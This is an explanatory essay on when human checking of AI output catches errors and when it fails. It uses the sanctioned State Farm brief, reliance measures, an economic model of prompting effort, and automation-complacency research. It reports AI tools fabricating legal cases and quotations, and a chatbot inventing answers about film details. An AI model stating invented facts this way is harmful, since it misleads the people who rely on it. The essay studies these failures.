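# When Human Checking Protects Against AI Errors, and When It Fails

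## What checking an AI's output involves

Human checking of AI output means trying to find and correct mistakes in it before anyone acts on it. For example, a lawyer looks up the cases in a brief that a chatbot drafted, or a doctor compares an AI's diagnosis with the scan. Much law and workplace policy relies on this checking. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, for instance, Elrod (2026), chief judge of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, recounted that the court had considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-written text, but decided that their existing duties were enough.

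Checking protects people from an AI's errors only if someone suspects that a check is needed, makes the effort to check, detects the error, and then repairs it. Nearly all of these steps failed in an insurance dispute in California.

In April 2025, lawyers for a homeowner suing the insurer State Farm filed a ten-page brief about access to the company's internal documents. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, and several quotations attributed to real judgments were invented. The sanctions order, on file with the lawyers' sworn declarations (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), describes the sequence of events almost hour by hour.

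The first failure was a lack of suspicion. A senior partner used three AI research tools to put together an outline, then emailed it to colleagues at a second firm without mentioning AI. He knew the state bar's guidance on AI errors, so he was aware of the general risk. His colleagues respected him and did not ask where the outline's cases came from. The associate who wrote the draft verified the cases he had found himself, but not those in the outline, because he believed someone had already checked them.

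No one checked the citations later either. The partner was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the filing, and assumed someone had already checked them. A partner at the other firm assumed that finalising the brief would include a citation check.

Michael Wilner, the retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, caught the errors when he read the brief. He found its authorities persuasive enough to look them up, but he could not find one of the cases or a long quotation that the brief attributed to another. He emailed the lawyers about both that afternoon.

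About two hours later the lawyers sent a revised brief. The new quotation was genuine but had the wrong page number. They had replaced the imaginary case with an Arizona ruling, but cited it for a statement about what California courts think. About half a dozen other AI errors remained because nobody had looked for them. One of the partners later explained that he had been confident the errors were mostly limited to those Wilner had spotted. After Wilner ordered the lawyers to account for every citation, two of them finally went through the whole brief. Within three days both had listed the same ten corrections, some of them only page numbers. Wilner threw out the brief, and the two firms paid $31,100.

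The last check shows that the lawyers, who had the document all along, could have found the errors. They failed through *passive reliance*, which means accepting AI output without checking it, or without checking more when its quality falls. This happens when people don't suspect a problem or don't make the effort to check. These lawyers did it twice, the second time after a judge had warned them.

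In *weak verification*, someone checks the output but finds few of its errors. A lawyer who had only typed each case name into a database would have caught the imaginary cases but missed the invented quotations from real ones. Elrod wrote that AI errors in court filings now often take this second form, which is harder to catch. The brief in *Fletcher* had 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, but the court concluded that the lawyer had taken no steps to verify anything, so the case is another example of passive reliance.

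Such cases continue to occur. Elrod cited a database that listed 239 American cases involving lawyers by February 2026. In July, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* (Loudon, 2026) reported a $10,500 penalty in New York for a lawyer who admitted not verifying AI research. These reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the briefs in which a lawyer caught the mistake before filing.

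### How the steps combine

Because every step has to succeed, the rates multiply. Take a user who checks half of an AI's outputs, notices 60% of the errors in what they check (the *detection rate*), and puts right 80% of the errors they notice (the *repair rate*):

$$0.50 \times 0.60 \times 0.80 = 0.24$$

Out of 100 errors, 50 are in outputs the user checks. The user notices 30 of those and fixes 24, so 76 get through. This tends to surprise people because none of the three rates (50%, 60% and 80%) seems negligent. If the other two rates stayed the same, fixing every error noticed would raise the share of errors fixed to only 30%, noticing every error in the checked outputs would raise it to 40%, and checking every output would raise it to 48%.

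This calculation holds only if errors are spread evenly across checked and unchecked outputs. If users check the half they find most suspicious, they remove 38% of all errors when that half contains 80% of them, but only 14% when it contains 30%. Users may suspect the wrong outputs. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on AI advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where the AI was less accurate.

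Huang and colleagues also put the later steps into a formula. When a worker hands a task to an AI, the chance that it ends up done correctly is

$$p_a + (1 - p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the chance that the AI gets the task right, *φ(s)* is the chance that checking with effort *s* exposes an error, and *p<sub>w</sub>* is the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it. Checking with no effort exposes no errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75% of the time (the values in the paper's illustration), a detection rate of 60% raises success from 65% to about 81%. The formula treats the worker's second attempt as independent of the AI's answer, so it overestimates the success of anyone who patches the AI's draft instead of starting afresh, as the State Farm lawyers did with their page number.

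### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers in this field define reliance as behavior, so a user who distrusts an AI but follows it to save time is still relying on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, describe the usual experiment, in which a person acts as judge, receiving advice from an AI and deciding what to do with it. The simplest measure is how often the person's answer matches the advice, but this also counts people who would have given the same answer without it. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before showing the advice and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they can also measure how far people move. Someone who first says 100, receives advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way, a "weight of advice" of 0.75.

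All of these show how much people rely on an AI. Whether they were right to rely on it depends on whether its advice was correct. People can accept or reject advice that is right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct output. The invented counts below cover one user's 100 yes-or-no decisions in each of two months, with an AI that is right 80 times each month.

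| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** (80 cases) | Correct acceptance: 72, then 78 | Under-reliance: 8, then 2 |
| **AI is wrong** (20 cases) | Over-reliance: 8, then 14 | Correct rejection: 12, then 6 |

The user makes 84 correct decisions in the first month (72 plus 12) and 84 in the second (78 plus 6), but the share of AI errors they catch falls from 60% to 30%. Accuracy equals the number of answers the AI gets right, plus the errors the user corrects, minus the right answers the user wrongly changes. It stays the same because the last two numbers both fell by six. An employer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the loss unless the AI got worse. If the AI got 40 of 100 answers wrong, a user who checked as they did in the first month would make 78 correct decisions, while one who checked as they did in the second would make about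 70.

This user had mostly become less willing to object, rather than worse at telling errors from correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) models checking tasks with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they raise the alarm. The usual measure of the first, *d′*, is the difference between the rates of correct and false alarms after each is converted to a position on the bell curve. This user's *d′* fell only slightly, from about 1.5 to 1.4, while their threshold for objecting rose.

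Experiments do not always report enough to draw such a table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance, and only eight reported under-reliance by that name, though ten used a related measure of how often people took correct advice after their first answer was wrong.

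Under-reliance has to count as a failure, because otherwise the best checker would be someone who rejects everything, which catches every error but makes the AI useless. In the first month above, the user got four more decisions right than the AI would have alone. If they had rejected 16 correct answers instead of eight, they would have got four fewer right than the AI. Peh and colleagues summarise experiments showing that people working with an AI do better on average than people working alone, but often do worse than either the person or the AI, whichever is better alone. Over-reliance and under-reliance can both cause that shortfall.

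The table also fits real documents less well than it fits yes-or-no questions. About two thirds of the citations in the State Farm brief were sound, so it would have been wrong to accept or reject the whole brief. When a question has more than two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer has only detected the error and still has to find the right answer.

### Errors of commission and of omission

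A user who follows wrong output makes an *error of commission*, for example by citing a non-existent case that an AI supplied. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as this kind of error. An *error of omission* is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a radiologist may miss a tumour that the software did not mark, or a lawyer may leave out the decisive precedent because it was not in the AI's output.

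False statements and omissions need different checks. To catch a false citation, a lawyer can look up each entry in the list using the reference given. To catch a missing one, the lawyer has to search the law again, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save. An omission also leaves nothing in the text to raise suspicion. If the State Farm outline had left out an important case, the partners' line-by-line review would not have found it, however careful it was. A detection rate measured only on errors visible in the text will therefore overstate how well people catch errors overall. An experiment that gives people advice on every question will rarely produce omissions.

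### If the AI gets worse

An *AI shock* is a change in AI quality that users do not control, such as an unexpected error or a drop in accuracy. *Protective effort* is what users do to limit the harm, by checking, correcting, re-prompting or redoing the work. Suppose an AI's errors rise from 10 to 20 per 100 outputs. A user who still removes 24% of them will let through about 15, up from between seven and eight. To keep that number from rising, the user must check more, detect more or repair more. When an AI gets worse, does human effort offset the extra errors?

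One view is that human checking can protect against AI errors because people check more when the AI does badly. Toney, Lubiani and Okunade (2026), in *Revealing Risk Preferences Through AI Prompting Effort*, formalize this in an economic model in which effort is worth most when the AI fails, though they add that this may hold less well under "automation bias, passive reliance, or weak verification". (Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence.) A second view is that people stop watching a machine that usually works, so they are least ready when it fails. A third, developed by Huang and colleagues, is that skipping the check is often rational for the worker, even when it harms the employer. A fourth is that careful people still miss errors when they have no independent way to see them. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this worry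 about language models, which state false things as fluently as true ones.

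## The view that people check more when the AI does badly

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways people can reduce a risk themselves instead of buying insurance. *Self-insurance* reduces the size of a loss, as a sprinkler system does by limiting fire damage. *Self-protection* reduces the probability of a loss, as a lightning rod does. People pay for both whether or not the loss occurs.

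Toney and colleagues apply this theory to AI. They argue that a lawyer who relies on a chatbot to draft a brief can't buy insurance against disgrace or discipline, so the lawyer has to reduce the risk by working on the AI's output. They call this work self-insurance in some places and self-protection in others. They compare it both to wearing a seatbelt, which makes an injury less severe, and to buying antivirus software, which makes an infection less likely. Their main conclusion depends on whether checking is more like wearing the seatbelt or buying the software.

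### How the model works

In the model, a user has a fixed amount of mental effort, *C*, to divide between two tasks, and the AI can help only with the first. In a clinic, the first task might be a diagnosis and the second a conversation with the patient. The user can put effort into working directly on the first task (*a*<sub>1</sub>), writing and refining prompts for the AI (*e*), and doing the second task (*a*<sub>2</sub>).

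The AI's contribution is *f*(*e*, *ξ*), measured by the effort the user would have needed to do the same work unaided. It grows with prompting effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. It also depends on *ξ*, the AI shock, which is high when the AI happens to do well and low when it does badly. The user doesn't know *ξ* in advance, and chooses the division of effort that gives the highest expected utility:

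$$\max_{a_1,\,e,\,a_2}\; E\big[U(a_1 + f(e,\xi),\; a_2)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_1 + e + a_2 = C$$

Everything then depends on what Toney and colleagues call Assumption 1:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial e\,\partial \xi} < 0$$

On this view, an extra unit of effort adds more when the AI does worse. One corrective prompt may greatly improve a draft that contains false citations, but another prompt adds almost nothing to a draft that is already excellent. Economists call this *substitution*, because effort can take the place of good luck with the AI's output.

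Although *e* stands for prompting effort, the assumption is also plausible for checking. In Huang and colleagues' formula, checking helps by exposing the tasks that the AI got wrong so that the worker can redo them. Suppose some extra checking raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points, and the worker redoes 75% of the exposed tasks correctly. If the AI gets 10 tasks in 100 wrong, the extra checking produces 0.75 more correct tasks. If it gets 40 wrong, the same checking produces 3 more correct tasks, because there are four times as many errors to find. This is the best argument for the hopeful view, and it requires no assumptions about psychology.

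How much effort should the user make? A unit of direct work always adds exactly one unit to performance on the first task. A unit of prompting adds *f<sub>e</sub>* (short for ∂*f*/∂*e*), which depends on the shock. The user should shift effort towards prompting until the last unit gives the same expected utility in either use. If *U*<sub>1</sub> is the value to the user of a little more performance on the first task, this means *E*[*U*<sub>1</sub>] = *E*[*U*<sub>1</sub>*f<sub>e</sub>*]. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the condition becomes

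$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_1, f_e) = E[U_1]\,\big(1 - E[f_e]\big)$$

The covariance is positive if *U*<sub>1</sub> and *f<sub>e</sub>* tend to be high at the same time. For a risk-neutral user, *U*<sub>1</sub> is constant, so the covariance is zero and the user stops prompting when the last unit of prompting adds one unit of performance on average. A risk-averse user values extra performance most when things have gone badly, which, by Assumption 1, is also when prompting adds most. The covariance is therefore positive, and *E*[*f<sub>e</sub>*] must be below one. Since returns to prompting diminish, a risk-averse user must prompt more than a risk-neutral user to reach that lower average return.

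Risk-averse users put more effort into prompting than risk-neutral ones, and risk-seeking users put in less (Theorem 1). Toney and colleagues compare the risk-averse user to an investor who accepts a lower average return on an asset that does well in a downturn. They conclude that organizations with more to lose from AI errors have stronger reasons to monitor and verify. Some people may therefore check more than others because an error would harm them more, not because others are careless or they generally distrust AI.

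### An example with numbers

Toney and colleagues illustrate the theorem with *f* = (*e* + *ξ*)<sup>*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* is between zero and one, and the utility function (*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*δ*</sup>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are performance on the two tasks. A user is risk-neutral when *δ* = 1 and risk-averse when *δ* is lower.

In an example with *ρ* = ½, a user has 100 minutes to spend, counted as one unit of effort, and *ξ* is equally likely to be 0 (the AI does badly) or 8/9 (it does well). Eleven minutes of prompting, or *e* = 1/9, gets the user 33 minutes' worth of work from the AI if it does badly and 100 if it does well. One more minute would add 1.5 minutes' worth in the bad case and 0.5 in the good case. The average gain equals the minute spent, so a risk-neutral user stops at 11 minutes. A risk-averse user with *δ* = ½ continues to 14 minutes.

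| | Risk-neutral user | Risk-averse user |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent prompting | 11 | 14 |
| Minutes of direct work on the first task | 11 | 12 |
| Minutes spent on the second task | 78 | 74 |
| First-task performance if the AI does badly | 44 | 49 |
| First-task performance if the AI does well | 111 | 113 |

The risk-averse user's extra effort helps more when the AI does badly, as the theory predicts, but it narrows the gap between a good and a bad result only from 67 to 64 minutes' worth of work. To get 100 minutes' worth from the AI when it does badly, the user would have to spend all 100 minutes prompting. So even when Assumption 1 holds and the user responds to it optimally, most of the harm from a bad shock can remain.

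### What people do after they see an algorithm err

Toney and colleagues support Assumption 1 with research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. They also cite findings that people notice mistakes in others' work more readily than in their own. They infer from this that users respond to bad output with quick corrective prompts but accept good output.

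*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the main experiments, five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used application data to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice predictions, some watched the model make 15, and some did both. All three groups saw the correct answer after each prediction. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

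People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it, even though it predicted better than they did. Among those who saw both the model's practice predictions and their own, the model was off by an average of 23 percentiles and the participants by 27. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale in the control group, but 2.5 among people who had seen it perform. People who had seen only their own errors did not lose significant confidence in themselves.

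Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They found it again when participants chose between the model and another person. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. Of these, 610 saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

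These results support part of the hopeful view, because they show that people react strongly to errors they can see. But Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people abandoned the model, and Toney and colleagues need evidence that people correct it. Participants had to accept or reject all of the model's predictions together, and they had to make their own predictions either way, so rejecting the model took no extra effort. In the economic model's terms, they preferred direct work (*a*<sub>1</sub>) to the AI. Assumption 1 instead implies that working on the AI's output becomes more worthwhile when that output is bad.

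Abandoning the model cost the participants money. In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own. This is under-reliance, and a person who abandons a tool after every visible error will stop using good tools as well as bad ones.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports later experiments that come closer to checking, because some participants could change the model's output. In the first, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, after learning that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its predictions. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. In another experiment,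 people were also more likely to use the model when they could adjust its predictions, but the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. The share who used the model was 47% when they couldn't change its predictions, 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2.

In the last experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to accept the model's predictions, adjust them within a limit or change them freely. Those who could change them freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them. After learning how far off the predictions had been, only the people who had no control became significantly less satisfied with the process and less confident in it. Control therefore made people more tolerant of errors. This helps an employer who wants staff to use a good algorithm, but it is hard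 to reconcile with the view that people become more vigilant after seeing an error and correct it.

Human adjustments sometimes help. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies, where experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced error, though their small ones were unnecessary. The researchers suggest that large adjustments may help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Participants in their own experiments had no such information, because the model used the same data they did.

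Aversion is also probably not people's usual attitude to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point out that millions already rely on algorithms to search, check spelling and choose films. This is compatible with the finding of aversion if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. In the 2015 experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts. But then the reaction that Toney and colleagues rely on begins only when users see an error, and those who never see one continue to trust the AI.

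### Effort before and after an error

The user in the economic model chooses how much to prompt before seeing the AI's response, while the experiments are about what people do after seeing it. Someone might prepare for possible errors without reacting to actual ones, or the reverse.

The risk-neutral user in the numerical example spends 11 minutes prompting, whether the AI then does well or badly. If the AI got worse without the user's knowledge, the user would still spend 11 minutes. Only a change in the user's expectations would change the effort.

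Now suppose the user sees how well the AI is doing before deciding how much effort to put into prompting. A minute of prompting is worth more than a minute of direct work as long as *e* + *ξ* is below ¼, so the user prompts until the sum reaches that level. If *ξ* falls from 0.15 to 0.05, the user prompts for 20 minutes instead of 10, which fully offsets the shock and keeps the AI's contribution at 50 minutes' worth of work. Risk aversion doesn't affect this choice because no uncertainty remains.

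This is protection in the full sense, and it follows from Assumption 1, but only for a user who can see the shock. Dietvorst and colleagues made errors visible by giving the correct answer after each practice prediction. Few people who use AI at work get such feedback. The State Farm lawyers learned of their first two errors only because the retired judge emailed them.

The theory could still hold over a longer period. A user who finds errors in today's output may expect more tomorrow and check for them. This requires users to find errors often enough to change their expectations. Testing it would mean making an AI less reliable and recording whether people check more. The algorithm-aversion experiments did not do this, since the accuracy of their models never changed.

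The model also doesn't establish whether any extra effort would go into checking. Toney and colleagues treat prompting, monitoring and verifying as similar kinds of protection, but also warn that people who spend more time improving an AI may oversee the final product less. A lawyer who spends another half hour refining prompts may get a brief with fewer false citations, but has half an hour less to find those that remain.

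### Why cautious people may not check more

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that people who dislike risk more do more to self-insure, but don't always do more to self-protect. Theorem 1 is therefore less obvious than it seems, although it sounds like common sense that people who dislike risk should do more to reduce it.

Suppose a consultant will earn $10,000 for a report drafted by an AI, but will lose $9,000 of it if an error gets through. A careful check costs $900 and lowers the chance of that loss by 10 percentage points. The check saves $900 on average, which equals its cost, so a risk-neutral consultant would be indifferent. A risk-averse consultant whose utility is the square root of their earnings would pay for the check in the first case below and refuse it in the second.

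| Chance that an error gets through | Earnings without the check | Earnings with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 15% to 5% | $10,000 (85%) or $1,000 (15%) | $9,100 (95%) or $100 (5%) |
| Falls from 80% to 70% | $10,000 (20%) or $1,000 (80%) | $9,100 (30%) or $100 (70%) |

The check costs the same in both cases and prevents the same number of failures. But it also makes the worst outcome worse, because a consultant who pays for the check and still misses the error ends up with $100 instead of $1,000. Risk-averse people care most about the worst outcomes. The check makes a good result almost certain when errors rarely get through, but when one probably will, the $900 mostly leaves the consultant poorer after a failure. Self-insurance would improve the worst outcome. If the consultant could spend the $900 to cut the loss from $9,000 to $3,000, they would have $6,100 after a failure instead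 of $1,000.

McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991), in *Paying to Improve Your Chances*, describe spending to improve the odds of success as insurance when success is likely and as a gamble when it is not. They proved that the more risk-averse of two people spends more when the probability of success is above a critical value, and less when it is below. That critical value depends on the people and on what they stand to gain or lose, so no single figure applies to all lawyers or all doctors.

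A similar condition can apply when people put money or effort into protection well before they learn whether they needed it, as they do when they check a document before filing it. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter analyse a two-period model. If people in the model can also save, more risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, but they choose more self-protection only when the probability of loss is small enough.

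Whether checking an AI's output reduces the size of a loss or its probability depends on how errors cause harm. If each wrong figure in a report costs a little money, finding half of them halves the loss, and Theorem 1 is a reasonable guide. If a single invented case is enough to get a lawyer sanctioned, checking mainly changes the probability of a sanction. The worst outcome is then an error that the lawyer looked for and missed, and a little more checking of the same kind may do nothing to help. Assumption 1 requires extra effort to help most in the worst outcomes, so the theorem's conclusion doesn't carry over to this kind of harm.

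This is a problem for the hopeful view, because the theory predicts extra checking from cautious people most reliably when failure is already unlikely. If an AI becomes so bad that some serious error will probably get through anyway, a cautious person may check less than a risk-neutral one, or stop using the AI. But Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result covers only how risk aversion affects effort. A check that catches a fixed share of errors still prevents more of them when there are more to find, whatever the checker's attitude to risk.

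### Where the assumption applies

Toney and colleagues call their interpretation of Assumption 1 "local rather than universal". They intend it for settings where bad output leads people to prompt again and monitor more, and they acknowledge automation research that finds both over-reliance and under-reliance. This restriction is sensible, but it limits what the model can predict. A hospital can't use the theorem to find out whether its doctors will respond to a failing AI, because the theorem is intended for settings where people do.

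Passive reliance does not reduce the value of checking, although it is one of the conditions under which they expect substitution to be weaker. In the earlier example, where the AI got 40 of 100 tasks wrong, some extra checking would have produced three more correct tasks. The same checking would help a user who accepts everything the AI produces just as much, but that user never does it.

Extra checking is worth less when verification is weak. If the extra checking raised the detection rate by one percentage point instead of 10, it would produce only 0.3 more correct tasks when the AI got 40 wrong, and 0.075 more when the AI got 10 wrong. It would still be worth four times as much with the worse AI, so Assumption 1 would hold. But a busy worker might reasonably decide that neither gain was worth the time.

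## The view that reliable machines make people stop watching

Toney and colleagues expect users to work harder when an AI does badly. But psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have long feared that people pay less attention to a machine the longer it works well, so they are least prepared when it fails. They call this reduced monitoring *complacency*.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task, because the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions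 look acceptable.

Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators don't monitor equipment well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

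Operators who rarely run the process by hand also get worse at it. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the early 1980s were depending on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

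Lapses of attention and loss of skill are separate problems. Inattentive people are less likely to check the machine's work, which leads to passive reliance. People who have lost skill are less likely to find errors when they check, which leads to weak verification. Both problems get worse as the machine improves. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

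Not every operator stops paying attention. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. They had a boring job with a lot of responsibility, and running the plant themselves was more interesting.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Bainbridge did not test her argument with an experiment. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first evidence that complacency harms performance. They ran two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Participants were supposed to catch any fault the system missed.

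For some participants, the system handled a constant share of faults, either 88% or 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching the faults their system missed. Overall, they caught about a third of those faults, while the others caught about four fifths.

High reliability can't be the whole explanation for this result, though researchers often cite it as evidence that people trust reliable machines too much. Some of the people with an unchanging system were using one that missed nearly half the faults. Steadiness seems to have mattered too, since the people who kept watching were those whose system kept changing. This gives some support to the hopeful view, although a switch every ten minutes is much more noticeable than most changes in a commercial AI.

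In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges. They were very good at catching the faults the system missed, whether or not its reliability changed. This suggests that the first group neglected the gauges largely because they had other work to do, as do most people who use AI at work. The result doesn't refute the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited, because the system missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes, which gave participants plenty to find.

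In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied errors of omission, in which people miss events that a machine doesn't announce, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Eighty students flew a simulated mission, half of them with a computer aid that announced events needing a response. The students knew that the aid was very reliable but imperfect and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

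In the omission result, the comparison group worked without the aid and caught nearly all of the events, so the events were easy to see. Having the aid made people worse at noticing them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), explains both kinds of error as problems of attention. People with several tasks take attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. An operator who has stopped looking at the gauges will miss a fault that the machine doesn't announce, and will follow a wrong recommendation because they never see the evidence against it. Some people look at the right gauge but don't take in what it shows.

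In the economic model, this is a user who divides a fixed amount of effort before knowing how well the AI will do, and gives almost none of it to the AI's task. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. If so, a policy that only reminds staff to check AI output will probably achieve little.

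### Why people miss rare errors

Reliability also affects people who do look. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. When tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find one.

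Part of the explanation may be that people demand more evidence before objecting when errors are rare. In signal detection theory, a checker who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should object only when the evidence favours an error by at least this ratio, where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong:

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

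If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the required ratio is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 99 when 1% are wrong. The table applies this rule to an imaginary checker who is good at telling wrong outputs from right ones (a *d′* of 3).

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors missed | Correct outputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |

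Even with the best possible rule, this checker misses about five of the 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and wrongly flags about one correct output. With the threshold from the first row, they would miss fewer than one error but wrongly flag 66 correct outputs.

So missing rare errors isn't always carelessness. The misses do harm when people adjust for how rare errors are but not for how bad it is to miss one. If missing an invented legal case is 99 times as bad as looking up a genuine one unnecessarily, the checker should keep the threshold from the first row even when only 1% of citations are false.

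A more reliable AI can still leave fewer errors in the final work. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, a checker would let through 16 errors per 1,000 outputs if the AI got 10% wrong, but only three if it got 1% wrong. The danger is that the AI could then get worse while the checker continued to miss 30% of errors. If the AI got 10% wrong again, 30 errors per 1,000 outputs would get through, nearly twice as many as before it improved.

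### How the habit of checking fades

People gradually stop doing things that no longer bring rewards, which psychologists call *extinction*. The main reward for checking is finding an error. If an AI gets 2% of its outputs wrong and a user catches 60% of the errors in what they check, they will find one error in every 83 checks on average. If they catch only 20%, they will find one in every 250. The AI therefore looks more reliable to the worse checker, who has less reason to keep checking even though they miss more errors.

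Skipping a check rarely has visible consequences either. This AI is right 98% of the time, and when it is wrong, the user may find out much later or never. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, each lapse that does no visible harm makes the next one more likely.

Habits that are rewarded occasionally usually fade more slowly than habits that are rewarded every time. Users who learned to check when their AI was unreliable may therefore keep checking for a while after it improves. People who start with a reliable AI may never develop the habit, like the later generations of plant operators that Bainbridge worried about.

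Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a machine fail more often on purpose to give people something to find, because operators would stop trusting it. She also described a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Someone who asks a chatbot a question receives a finished answer and decides whether to use it, rather than monitoring a process for half an hour. Recent experiments test whether people examine such answers, but most don't first give people long experience with a reliable AI, so they test only part of the complacency view.

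In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI had cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The two results come from different experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The drop in "I don't know" answers is from an experiment with 310 people. The accuracy figures combine three later experiments and cover only participants who had no money at stake.

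Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model trained mostly on online text would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented one. In most of the experiments, people who asked for advice saw one of three answers that the model had generated earlier.

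The researchers then tested whether money would make people more careful. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. Among these participants, access to AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 21% to 2% and correct answers from 33% to 17%. Under these rules, it pays to answer only if you are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI reported average confidence of about 74%, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they lost about six cents per question, compared with about one cent for people without AI.

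Putting money at stake changed behaviour a little. People asked for advice 4.9 times out of six, down from 5.4, and accuracy among people with AI rose from 10% to 17%. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people who saw it answered "I don't know" 1% of the time without money at stake and 7% with it. People who saw no advice gave that answer 35% of the time without money at stake and 39% with it.

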